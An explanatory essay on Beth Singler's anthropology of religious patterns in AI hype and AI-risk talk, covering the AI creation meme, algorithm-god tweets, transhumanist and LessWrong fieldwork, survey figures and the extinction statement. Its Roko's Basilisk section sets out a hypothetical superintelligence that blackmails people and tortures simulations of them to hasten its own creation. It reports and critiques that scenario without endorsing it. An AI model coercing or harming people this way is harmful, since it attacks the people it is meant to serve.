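# Beth Singler on religious patterns in talk of AI risk and superintelligence

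## How religious ideas enter secular talk about AI, according to Singler

Beth Singler is an anthropologist who studies what people believe and say about artificial intelligence (AI). Her central claim is that people with no religion still picture AI's future in forms inherited from religion, such as an all-knowing being, an end of days, and a life after death. She includes many of the people who build or promote AI and many who fear it or warn against it.

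Singler trained in the study of new religious movements, religions of recent origin that newspapers tend to call cults. She wrote her Cambridge doctorate on the Indigo Children, a New Age movement that describes certain children and adults in both evolutionary and spiritual terms. According to her curriculum vitae (2026), she began research on AI in February 2016 at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, and has been an assistant professor at the University of Zurich since October 2022. Her 2024 book, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction*, sorts religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation. Lemasters (2024) explains in a review that the second half applies the same scheme to new religious movements and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death.

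Singler often refers to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the Singularity, a predicted point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond what people can foresee. She also refers to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Two overlapping movements have done much to get AI counted among such risks. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Its members try to reason better and have long discussed AI risk. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and treat AI risk as one of their main causes.

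Singler herself uses these words more loosely. In an essay for the Sea of Faith Network, she warns that superintelligence and the Singularity are different, and groups them as "exponential views of AI". Elsewhere she blurs the distinction. In Marketplace's *For many, AI is a religious experience* (2023), a radio interview, she describes the Singularity as "this future AI that's going to be all-powerful", which makes it a being rather than a moment in history. That matters for her argument because a being is much easier to compare with God. In her chapter for Campbell and Cheong (2023), *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture*, she ties existential risk to "fully sentient" AI, although the usual arguments for the risk do not require a machine to feel anything.

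### The claim in its first popular form

Singler put her case to a general audience in *fAIth* (2017), an essay for the magazine Aeon. In a passage that also circulates as *Why is the language of transhumanists and religion so similar?*, she lists the parallels. The Singularity is both a god-like being of infinite knowledge and a rapture. Uploading a mind to a computer is an escape from the flesh, and an eternal simulation of suffering is hell. There are also prophets, some of whom work for Google, and evangelists in smart suits. She concludes that religious ideas are at work in this talk "consciously and unconsciously".

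Some items on the list are stronger evidence than others. "Evangelist" is an ordinary job title in the technology business. In an extract that RealClearReligion carried in 2017, Singler says it is the media who call Ray Kurzweil, the Google executive best known for predicting the Singularity, a prophet. Such words may just be habit. The afterlife and the end of days are better evidence because the resemblance is in what people expect to happen.

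Singler draws on the historian Keith Thomas to explain why secular speakers would fail to notice religious ideas in their own talk about AI. In an older view, history moved in cycles and wisdom lay in recovering what earlier people knew. From the 16th century, Europeans increasingly believed that knowledge accumulates. Singler argues that anyone who thinks this way will see religion as a leftover from an earlier stage, and so is unlikely to look for it in a forecast about machines.

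### From speculation to a familiar God

According to Singler, religious ideas enter secular talk about AI when people speculate. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview for a futures magazine, she observes that highly speculative talk leads people to ask about the nature of reality, personhood and human purpose. In Singler and Cotter (2020), *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*, a podcast interview, she adds death and suffering, the two problems that transhumanists most want technology to solve. Someone who asks whether an uploaded mind would still be the same person, for example, is asking about the soul, whatever word they use for it.

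Nobody has encountered a superintelligence, so people who describe one have to imagine most of it. Singler told Cotter that even "aggressively atheist" speakers draw on their surroundings to do this, above all on Western ideas of God rooted in the Abrahamic religions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). In the Farsight interview, she calls this "epistemic osmosis". Believers and unbelievers share a culture, and centuries-old ideas pass from one group to the other without anyone deciding to adopt them. *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (Singler and Eiviler, 2025) describes a shared religious past as the most common resource people have for explaining what they cannot otherwise put into words. But some of the borrowing is deliberate. Singler reports that certain groups openly want to use religion as a "technology" for drawing people into their vision of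 the future.

Singler describes the idea of God that enters secular talk about AI as mostly Western European and Protestant in origin, and as "very reductionist". This God is all-knowing, all-powerful and, with a question mark, all-good. Predicted AI fits that description easily. If machines grow steadily smarter and surveillance systems feed them ever more data, they will know more and be able to do more, so a speaker who defines a god by knowledge and power can readily call them "god-like". More particular deities fit less well. Singler gives the example of the Hindu goddess Durga, whose character is so specific that only a specific version of AI could match her. The doubt about God's goodness also has a counterpart in talk about AI, since in the Marketplace interview Singler locates the existential fear in the effort to make AI good and have it share human values.

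In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), Singler quotes an objection from within the futurist world to likening superintelligence to a god. Yudkowsky's early work described a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would administer the world roughly as a systems operator administers a network. Mitchell Howe, in a Q&A on the idea, denied that the Sysop was a god. It would expect no worship, could take no credit for creating the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. Howe is right about these differences, and they are large. They weaken the comparison more than the claim that futurists borrow from religion, since a speaker can adopt part of an old idea and drop the rest.

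There is less evidence that secular talk about AI absorbs religious ideas from the surrounding culture than that it resembles them. If people do absorb these ideas from their culture, people in other cultures should draw on other religions, and some do. Singler cites a chapter by Robert Geraci and Steven Kaplan, who met people that placed AI in a Hindu scheme of ages, in which Kalki, the last incarnation of the god Vishnu, arrives at the end of the present age to restore the world. But these people already think in Hindu terms, so they are weak evidence of what happens to atheists. It may also be that anyone who thinks hard about death and the future arrives at similar answers without borrowing from religion. Singler raised this possibility with Cotter, asking whether people are "bound to repeat these shapes". She answered "I don't know" and called it the ongoing question in her work.

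### Two small studies

Singler closely observes small cases, including two from 2020. One is about illustrations based on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, the scene on the Sistine Chapel ceiling in which God's finger almost touches Adam's. Illustrators have often redrawn it with one human hand and one robotic hand, which Singler calls the "AI creation meme". She collected 79 examples. She found 76 by searching Google Images for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching", and added three she had come across elsewhere, including the illustration on a European Commission page about its expert group on AI. She then manually recorded the colours, the backgrounds, the positions of the hands and the kind of website.

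In 53 of the images, the machine's hand was in Adam's place and the human hand was in God's. In the other 26, the positions were reversed. Stock image sellers supplied 38 of the pictures. Many others illustrated business and technology sites, where the topic gave no reason to mention the creation of man.

So a biblical scene circulates widely in secular settings. Singler's study can't establish how common it is among all pictures of AI, because a search for "touching" will find touching hands, and she offers her collection only as an indicative sample. She also worked from the images alone, without interviewing the people who drew or chose them. She attributes the reversal in 26 of the pictures to design, though it could be read as a prophecy that machines will create humans. Many of the pictures also show a spark between the fingertips, which Michelangelo did not paint. Singler traces the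 spark to Luigi Galvani's experiments with electricity on dead frogs and to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, so part of what looks biblical in these pictures comes from science and fiction.

The other study concerns a phrase. Singler noticed people on Twitter writing that the algorithm had "blessed" them, and a search turned up 181 tweets with the words "blessed by the algorithm", the earliest from September 2014 and the latest from October 2019. (She gave Cotter the same figure.) She coded them by hand into seven types:

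| Type of tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| No stated context ("Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm") | 54 |
| Luck in gig-economy work, such as driving for Lyft | 33 |
| Success or failure of the user's own posts or videos | 31 |
| Good recommendations, for example from Spotify | 19 |
| Specifically religious elements, such as prayers or altars | 15 |
| Negative or cynical remarks | 7 |
| Science fiction references | 3 |
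| Two types at once | 19 |

Singler is interested in how people think they can earn the algorithm's blessing. The tweets mention several ways to win a god's favor: paying, praying, being virtuous, being lucky, being chosen, or selling your soul. She takes this as a sign that users think the algorithm has intentions, partly because the companies do not show how it decides. Some users wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, perhaps because each platform has its own system. The plural does not fit easily with the single God of her general account, and Singler accepts that the technology itself can suggest new forms of belief.

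Only 26 of the 181 tweets, about one in seven, had any specifically religious element beyond the phrase itself, even counting the mixed cases. Much of the traffic followed a single tweet of March 2018, in which Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, repeated the phrase from a Lyft driver. Three of the tweets referred to Singler's own talks, and she joked to Cotter that she was "muddling the field site". She does not claim that the usage is spreading. People also thank the "thrift gods" for a find in a second-hand shop, and nobody takes this to mean that they worship the shop. Singler's reply, which she and Eiviler restate, is that thrift gods do not shape anyone's life, whereas algorithms now affect people's finances, their health care and even what happens on battlefields. That is a good reason to take the phrase seriously as a comment on power, but a weaker reason to call it religious.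 The tweets are about recommendation and dispatch systems, so Singler is making her own inference when she extends the point to superintelligence.

### Implicit religion and declared churches

Most of this material is what Singler, following the scholar Edward Bailey, calls implicit religion, meaning beliefs or practices that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) she applies the term to the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with its own will. She treats groups that declare themselves religious separately.

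One of these is the Turing Church, a transhumanist movement that grew out of several online communities. Giulio Prisco, a founding member, hopes that humanity will find gods among the stars, build gods in the form of AI, become gods and raise the dead with advanced technology. Prisco describes God in two ways, as intelligent life that gradually gains complete mastery of space and time, and as the operator of a computer simulation in which everyone already lives. Prisco also wants to use existing religions as "viral vectors" for ideas based on science, and complains that most transhumanists recoil from anything that sounds like religion. Transhumanism therefore includes both implicit and explicit religion.

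The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church for an AI god, in 2015 (the date given in Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*). Levandowski argued that if an AI does everything a god can do, then it is a god for all practical purposes. Singler compares this argument to a Turing test for divinity, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. A believer will find the idea absurd, she says, while someone who thinks that people have always made their gods may see nothing new in it. Singler takes neither side because she practises methodological agnosticism, which means studying what people believe without ruling on whether it is true. For the same reason, she will not call such churches fake.

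Singler thinks that implicit religious talk about AI can feed explicit AI religion, and she compares this to the growth of Jediism. Some people wrote "Jedi" on the 2001 British census as a joke or a protest, and the discussion that followed made the religion seem more legitimate to others. Jokes about algorithm gods might do the same for AI churches. Singler grants that a much larger, offline study would be needed to show that the tweets have any such effect.

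### What Singler takes from Geraci

Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, had made the comparison with religious apocalypses years earlier, in essays from 2006 onward and in the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it. Geraci read the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, and found the same four parts in both:

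1. The world divides into two opposed halves. For Moravec and Kurzweil these are mind and body, or machine and biology.
2. The believer feels alienated from the present world, here because biological minds learn slowly and die.
3. A glorious new world is coming, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", a universe of computation.
4. People enter it in a transformed state, by uploading their minds into machines.

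The order of events also matches. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world, and in the AI version, technology builds an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life. A shared sequence is harder to dismiss as coincidence than scattered words like "prophet", but it applies to fewer people. It fits authors who promise uploading, while someone who only expects a badly designed AI to kill people holds few of the four beliefs.

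Singler takes from Geraci the idea that AI can play the part of a single god in an apocalyptic story, and the point that the biblical apocalypse was good news for the faithful. She also agrees with him that catastrophic AI scenarios, and debates about giving AI the right values, are products of an apocalyptic culture. She has reservations about the idea that AI fills a vacant "god-space". This idea can support the secularisation thesis, the theory that religion retreats as science and technology advance, which she rejects. It also implies that religion is only a response to need, when people also take up religious ideas out of desire, or because the ideas are beautiful or spread well online.

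Singler adds to Geraci's work partly by using different sources. Geraci mainly studied books by a few well-known authors, while Singler studies forums, stock photographs and passing remarks by Lyft drivers. She also addresses fear. Kurzweil and Moravec are optimists, but much of the talk about AI since has been fearful. According to Geraci and Robinson, Singler argues that anxiety underlies both the hopeful and the fearful visions, which allows her to study Kurzweil's promises and Yudkowsky's warnings together.

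## Singler's fieldwork among transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists

In a 2019 article, Singler describes two groups she observed discussing AI and the future of humanity, one at a transhumanist conference in Britain and the other on LessWrong. She presents the first as a case of existential hope, the expectation that AI will bring human flourishing, and the second as a case of existential despair, the expectation that it will bring domination or extinction. She treats both as apocalypticism, the expectation that the present order will soon end in ruin, in a perfected world, or in one followed by the other.

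### The transhumanist conference

A philosophical society started by undergraduates ran the two-day conference at an old British university. Singler does not name the society, the speakers or the place. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only about 60 people came. Most were young white men studying philosophy or a science, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. Singler took part in the discussions. On the first day she joined a group for people who knew nothing of the society's aims, although she had studied similar ideas before.

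The society hoped to find, by reason alone, one rule that could guide every other ethical decision. A speaker whom Singler calls E, the leader of a separate transhumanist organisation, thought the aim should be to end suffering. Natural selection had left people greedy and discontented, E argued, and technology could make them happier from birth. In the discussion afterwards, people brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E answered that low moods go with subordination and defeat, so happier citizens would be more active and want to explore. People then discussed "posthumans" who would live among the stars and leave a disposable Earth behind.

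Singler sees in this the apocalyptic pattern Geraci described, with technology taking God's role. The new bodies and the end of death fit that pattern, but she reports neither a day of judgment nor a date for the change. E's plan to alter people from birth also sounds more like biotechnology than AI.

In the newcomers' group, Singler suggested that the search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk of a deity on which existence and morality rest. The others strongly denied it. She still concludes that such groups draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously". She may be right, since people often don't know where their ideas come from. But if agreement would have supported her reading and denial doesn't count against it, asking the participants was a weak test. This was also a philosophy society, and moral philosophers have long looked for a foundation for ethics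 that doesn't depend on God.

### The members of LessWrong

Singler studied LessWrong by reading it without posting, and she describes its users with a 2016 survey. The respondents' average age was 28. For sex at birth, 2,021 answered male, 393 female and 6 other, while 662 gave no answer. She counts 2,059 of 3,181 respondents as white and non-Hispanic. Of those who answered the question on religion, 84.2% held no religious views, yet only 29.9% came from families without a religious affiliation.

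The last two figures support her case. If they describe roughly the same people, more than half of the respondents were unbelievers from religious families, who could have picked up religious ideas at home before giving up the beliefs. In *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*, the median respondent gives a 1% chance that a god created the universe.

### Roko's Basilisk, step by step

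Singler's main example from LessWrong is Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help to create it. Roko was the member who posted it. The basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and here merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. People will build a superintelligence and succeed in giving it good values. Roko had in mind Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress.
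2. This AI would want to have existed sooner, because some 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved them.
3. It would weigh harms and benefits as a strict utilitarian does, so it would torture some people if the threat of torture saved more.
4. A threat can work backwards in time, on people who foresee it.
5. The AI could reach even the dead by running simulations of them, and a person should care about such a simulation as about themselves.
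6. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so they are the ones the AI would punish.

The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. Once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources and cannot change what they did. Causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, therefore gives the AI no reason to do it. Roko relied instead on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed.

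Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the difference between causal and timeless decision theory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and timeless decision theory recommends cooperating. The choices match because the same reasoning produces both, not because one causes the other, and that could also be true of two agents who live centuries apart. If a person today could work out exactly how a future AI will reason, the AI's policy of punishing people could influence that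 person before the AI existed.

Roko called the result an "ominous possibility". In the original version, the AI threatens people who already worry about existential risk but give less than all their disposable income to reducing it. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, describes a cheap way out that Roko also offered them. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of the quantum universe, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch, and a firm promise to donate the winnings would be enough to escape the threat.

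Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), but many retellings reverse his purpose. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

### Pascal's wager and hell

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler considers how this argument draws on older religious ones. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because they lose little if they are wrong, and gain heaven and avoid hell if they are right. Roko's argument also sets a limited loss now against a terrible punishment later, from a being that may never exist. Singler reports that some LessWrong members saw the likeness, either naming Pascal or saying they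 had heard it all before in Sunday school. This is better evidence than she had from the conference, because the people she was studying made the comparison themselves.

The two arguments have drawn the same reply. Critics of Pascal say that a different god might punish the people who took the wager, and people have answered Roko by imagining a rival superintelligence built to prevent the Basilisk. But Pascal wanted readers to believe in God, while Roko wanted them to change the design of the AI. Unlike Pascal's God, the Basilisk can exist only if somebody builds it.

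The comparison with hell is looser. Roko wrote of "a living hell", but only for some of the people already working against existential risk, "say, the least generous half". Those who ignored the problem would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty". This is nearly the reverse of a hell for unbelievers. Roko also called the AI's punishment unjust, whereas Christians have traditionally held that God's punishment is just.

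The picture of damnation may well owe something to Christianity, but the reasoning that leads to it came from decision theory. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong had posted about "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong four months earlier, after Yudkowsky described it at a decision theory workshop.

Singler is interested in the boundary that LessWrong members draw between themselves and religion, and does not try to judge whether the argument works. In an interview for Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, she also comments on utilitarianism's appeal to people in technology and says that its emphasis on numbers can leave out "the messier aspects of human experience".

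### Yudkowsky's reaction

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and, largely in capitals, told people not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. Within four hours of Roko's post, Yudkowsky had deleted it along with the discussion. The ban on the topic lasted about five years. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and Singler treats this as strong evidence of existential despair. Roko had already mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares about the idea. (The institute, a non-profit where Yudkowsky works on AI, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

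Yudkowsky later explained his reaction on Reddit, and the Alignment Forum quotes his explanation at length. He said he was shocked that someone who thought they had found an idea that would get people tortured would post it publicly online. He never believed Roko's version, but he feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He also said that shouting at Roko had been foolish.

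Yudkowsky also argued that the threat fails. An AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying it out, though he admitted that timeless decision theory weakens this objection. He also argued that the AI would do better to let people believe the threat and then not carry out the torture, and that nobody knows the AI's reasoning in enough detail to rule out such a bluff. Finally, people who firmly refuse to give in to blackmail leave the blackmailer with no reason to try it.

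Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, which said Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", sounds more worried than the later account. A fear of unknown variants could explain the worry. But outsiders understandably thought Yudkowsky believed the argument, especially when the ban kept LessWrong members from explaining what they thought.

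### How many people believed it?

The 2016 survey had a section on the Basilisk. Of the respondents, 1,521 (73.2%) knew what it was.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%), who thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt anxiety about the Basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%), who said they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
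| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%), who said they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

Even 5.1% may be too high. Eight people said the argument was correct after saying they had heard of the Basilisk but did not know what it was, and a few people in any survey will agree to almost anything. But the survey came six years after the post, and many respondents had by then moved from LessWrong to other sites, so it can't show what readers felt in July 2010.

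Singler's account concerns fear more than belief, and about a fifth of the respondents had felt some anxiety. People can fear an argument they reject, and *Roko's basilisk* mentions some who suffered serious distress while "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". For most people, though, the fear was brief. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave a length of time. Of these, 711 chose an hour or less, and 13 chose a month or more.

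It is also a poor guide to what LessWrong members expected of the future. In *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*, the median respondent took the risk of disaster seriously without despairing, giving humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than nine people in ten. As the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, 22.5% chose an engineered pandemic, 20.6% nuclear war and 17.2% unfriendly AI. Many also shared the hopes of the transhumanists. Almost half thought that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, could work in principle. Singler assigns these two attitudes to separate groups, but this one community held both.

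The Basilisk continued to worry some people after 2010. Singler quotes a Twitter user who, in 2018, was choosing not to have children if an AI would make them suffer "in a Roko's basilisk way". Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small group called the Zizians, wrote about coming to believe that trying to save the world would lead to torture by unfriendly AIs. These cases show that the idea can influence individuals' beliefs and decisions, but they are little evidence of how it affected the thousands of other people who read the same forum.

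### Why the idea frightens people

Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". She looks for moments when people express fear, describes the forms it takes, and asks what in their culture shaped it. She gives the example of the Druze, a religious community in the Middle East who believe in reincarnation. A Druze child who fears water may say they drowned in an earlier life, and an outsider would have to know about the belief to understand the fear.

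Singler applies the same method to Twitter. In October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas, its humanoid robot, leaping over obstacles. Users responded with short expressions of dread, often as jokes or memes, and with references to Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. On LessWrong, she finds long philosophical arguments instead of jokes, but she thinks anxiety drives them too.

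To explain the anxiety, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Garden soil becomes dirt on a dinner plate because it breaks our sense of where things belong. Singler proposes that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. The Basilisk is doubly out of place, since it is a mind in a machine and seems to act on the present from the future.

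This fits the reaction to Atlas well, but it fits LessWrong less well because the site's members had discussed machine minds for years and expected them. It also doesn't explain why people react so differently to the same machine. During the transhumanist conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One speaker was pleased, having won a bet on when this would happen, while a Twitter user who watched a game wrote "NOW I'm scared". Temperament may explain some of the difference. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the Basilisk.

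### Prophecy, pledges and donations

Singler points out that prophets not only predict but also tell people what is wrong with how they live and what they must do about it. E did this at the conference by condemning the suffering that evolution had left behind and telling the young academics that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Singler finds the same pattern around the Basilisk. Critics had accused its promoters of using fear to raise money for AI research, and she remarks that some might compare such donations to the indulgences that the medieval Church sold.

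Bensinger replies that critics never give an example of anyone using the argument to ask for money. The survey gives the critics little support. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but together they gave about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total, which was in proportion to their numbers. They may have donated because they already took AI risk seriously. Among those who had ever worried about the Basilisk, the most common donation was $10, a small sum for anyone trying to appease an AI that demands everything. Roko's lottery ticket is closer to an indulgence than these donations are.

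Singler extends the argument to effective altruism. Members of Giving What We Can, an organisation within the movement, pledge to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations can use it best. The pledge is not legally binding, though members can have their giving checked each year and expect some helpful peer pressure. Singler calls this "a form of secular tithing", which begins with a spoken ritual. The percentage and the public promise resemble a tithe, but a church usually receives its own members' tithes, while people who take the pledge choose where their money goes. The pledge also doesn't mention AI or the end of the world, so it is evidence of a religious form in effective altruism but not of an apocalyptic one.

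If anxiety drives people to act, anxious people should give more, but *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* does not show this pattern. It reports that 29.6% of respondents had felt moral anxiety over effective altruism, and another 10.9% had felt it because they worry about everything. Among self-described effective altruists, the anxious gave an average of $1,842 a year and the rest $1,838. Among everyone else, the anxious gave less, $258 against $480. Anxiety may still help to recruit people, since about half of the anxious respondents called themselves effective altruists, compared with about a third of the others, but it is just as possible that joining the movement made them anxious.

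Singler also remarks that it is "eminently logical" for effective altruists who expect superintelligence to be the best source of human flourishing to give money towards creating it. She may be right about anyone who holds that belief, but the survey suggests that few donors acted on it. Respondents, about 39% of whom called themselves effective altruists, had given about $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation in the previous year, about $142,000 to MIRI, and another $169,000 to other charities that work to reduce existential risk. MIRI's supporters gave mainly because they feared what a badly designed superintelligence would do. Her remark has some basis in MIRI's early years, when the institute hoped to bring about a friendly superintelligence before anyone made a dangerous one, though even then donors were paying for protection from AI as well as for its benefits.

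## What Singler concludes about AI hype and the truth of risk claims

While discussing AI gods with Farsight, Singler called her position "always methodologically agnostic". She does not infer from the religious forms in which people picture superintelligence that their forecasts are no better than predictions of the Second Coming. In the 2020 interview by Singler and Cotter, she compared the attempt to build a non-human intelligence to creating aliens on Earth, and said she was "very agnostic" about whether it would succeed.

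This was an opinion about a technology, unlike her agnosticism about gods, which is a rule of method. She gave the opinion almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and new evidence could change it.

Singler (2018), in a short conference piece, also argues that people who discuss prophecy care too much about whether it comes true. She criticises *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger described a small group of UFO-focused spirit mediums who expected the world to end. Festinger developed the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, to explain how the group coped when it didn't. Singler objects that this explanation leaves out the moral commentary in what the mediums said. She makes the same point about AI prophecies in her 2019 article.

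That is a good reason to study what prophets say as well as whether they are right. But in a warning about AI, the moral advice usually depends on the prediction. Suppose someone says that companies should stop training larger models because a future model might kill everyone. The advice is urgent if the danger is real, but following it would be a serious mistake if the danger is imaginary. Singler can leave open whether the danger is real, but a government has to judge that when it decides whether to restrict training. Her comparison with religion doesn't refute the warning, because a warning can follow a religious pattern and still be correct.

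### AI that only gets better

Singler criticises some ways of talking about AI. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, her 2025 talk to the Sea of Faith Network, she reports that a Google engineer told her, "The AI we have today, is the worst AI we'll ever have." She calls this a "teleological" view, one in which AI's history has a direction and a destination. She also hears some accelerationism in it, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible to solve humanity's hardest problems, since better AI depends on faster research, more computing power and more data.

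The engineer's sentence is more modest than that. It would be true even if progress stopped tomorrow, as long as nobody lost the existing models. The engineer mentions no destination here, and someone could agree with the sentence and still want development to slow down. Many people who warn about AI are afraid because they expect it to improve. The engineer may have said more, but Singler quotes only this.

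Her phrase "exponential views of AI" is also vague. In mathematics, exponential growth means growth by a fixed proportion in each period, such as doubling every year, and it has no end point. Singler uses the phrase more loosely for the expectation that AI will keep getting smarter. A claim that a particular measure of AI is growing exponentially can be checked against data, and Singler offers no data against it. Her objection works better against people who take the growth for granted or think it must end in a perfected world.

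*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter by another writer in a book Singler edited with Fraser Watts, suggests that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a total change and a perfected age. It describes artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human intelligence, as a goal that "always seems to be in the future", though this is true of any goal that has not yet been reached. In her *Introductory Speech* (2025) to a conference in Zurich, Singler describes the expected date coming closer. In 2016 people assumed that superintelligence was a long way off. By 2025 Kurzweil had gone from calling the Singularity "near" to calling it "nearer", and Singler joked that she was waiting for a book called "The Singularity is Behind You!" By then, some chatbot users thought the Singularity had arrived.

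Singler also told the Zurich conference how such expectations affect policy. At the AI summit in Paris that year, French president Emmanuel Macron reaffirmed a €109 billion investment and used the word "accelerate" 19 times. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said the United States was pivoting to acceleration. Governments also want fast progress for ordinary reasons, such as competition with each other, so these speeches are weak evidence of a religious pattern. Singler thinks chatbots have made people more hopeful, because a machine people can talk to seems like one they could persuade, though she admits she "can't quantify that shift".

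### Robots as persons and AI as saviour

Singler is least agnostic about Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship, magazines put it on their covers, and people sent it declarations of love on Twitter. Singler told Cotter that the nicest word she could find for it was "puppet", because people script many of its conversations and puppeteers help operate it. She asked its Twitter account whether, as a Saudi citizen, it had a passport and travelled by plane. The reply was that it travelled in the hold with the luggage but dreamed of sitting with the other passengers and looking out of the window. Singler called this "disingenuous" because a person was typing the answers.

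This criticism of Sophia is about whether a person or a machine wrote the replies, so it doesn't depend on any view about the future. But it doesn't apply to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generate their own replies. For these systems, Singler argues instead that people treat fluent language as a sign of intelligence and so overestimate any machine that talks back. Every week, people send her examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" they believe they have met in chatbots. She compares their reaction to the Barnum effect, in which people take a general statement, such as a horoscope, to be about them in particular. This explains how a user might misjudge a chatbot, but it doesn't show what the chatbot can do.

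Singler also criticises stories of AI as a saviour. In the 2025 talk, she says that policymakers present AI as a way to fix climate change, transform medicine and lengthen human life, and that even secular versions of this promise treat AI as "salvation". She objects to the technology's harm to the environment and its reliance on workers in poor countries. She had already told Cotter that many products sold as AI depended on people who earned less than the minimum wage for reading and listening to users' data. She prefers to avoid language models because companies built them on authors' work without consulting the authors.

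People who expect AI to repair the climate may find its energy use easier to excuse. Singler gives no figures for energy or wages, and she does not weigh AI's harms against its benefits. She grants that some people find AI very useful, and that it could free religious leaders from administration to spend more time with people. She calls the use of authors' writing "plagiarism", but whether that use breaks copyright law is a separate question.

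### The extinction statement

Singler criticizes risk claims most directly in her 2023 chapter for Campbell and Cheong, "How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Question the Apocalyptic AI". She was responding to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed it. Singler calls the sentence "full of apocalyptic portents" and asks whether people should be afraid, but she doesn't answer yes or no.

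Singler looks at who benefits from claims about existential risk. She describes the risk as a story about a "god-to-come" that only certain people can placate and control. She says these people want regulation that they guide and that leaves present-day capitalism as it is. This is a fair suspicion about the heads of AI companies, who may well gain from rules they help to write, though a warning that benefits a company can still be true. The suspicion fits other people less well. In their introduction to the same book, Campbell and Cheong mention Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google over the risk and so gave up a position in the industry.

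Singler also describes a "growing schism" between people concerned with "AI Risk" and people concerned with "AI Ethics", who study harms such as biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. She likens it to the division in some religions between believers who work in the present and believers who wait for the end. Her example is the Millerites, 19th-century Americans who neglected their farms because they expected Jesus to return. On this view, people who fear a distant catastrophe may neglect what needs doing today.

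But the Millerites serve as a warning only because Jesus didn't return. If he had, nobody would blame them for leaving their crops unharvested. So the example assumes that the prophecy was false, and Singler elsewhere declines to assume that about AI. She reports that AI ethicists accused some signatories of ignoring their research on actual harms. That is a real complaint, but it doesn't show that work on extinction has reduced work on bias or jobs.

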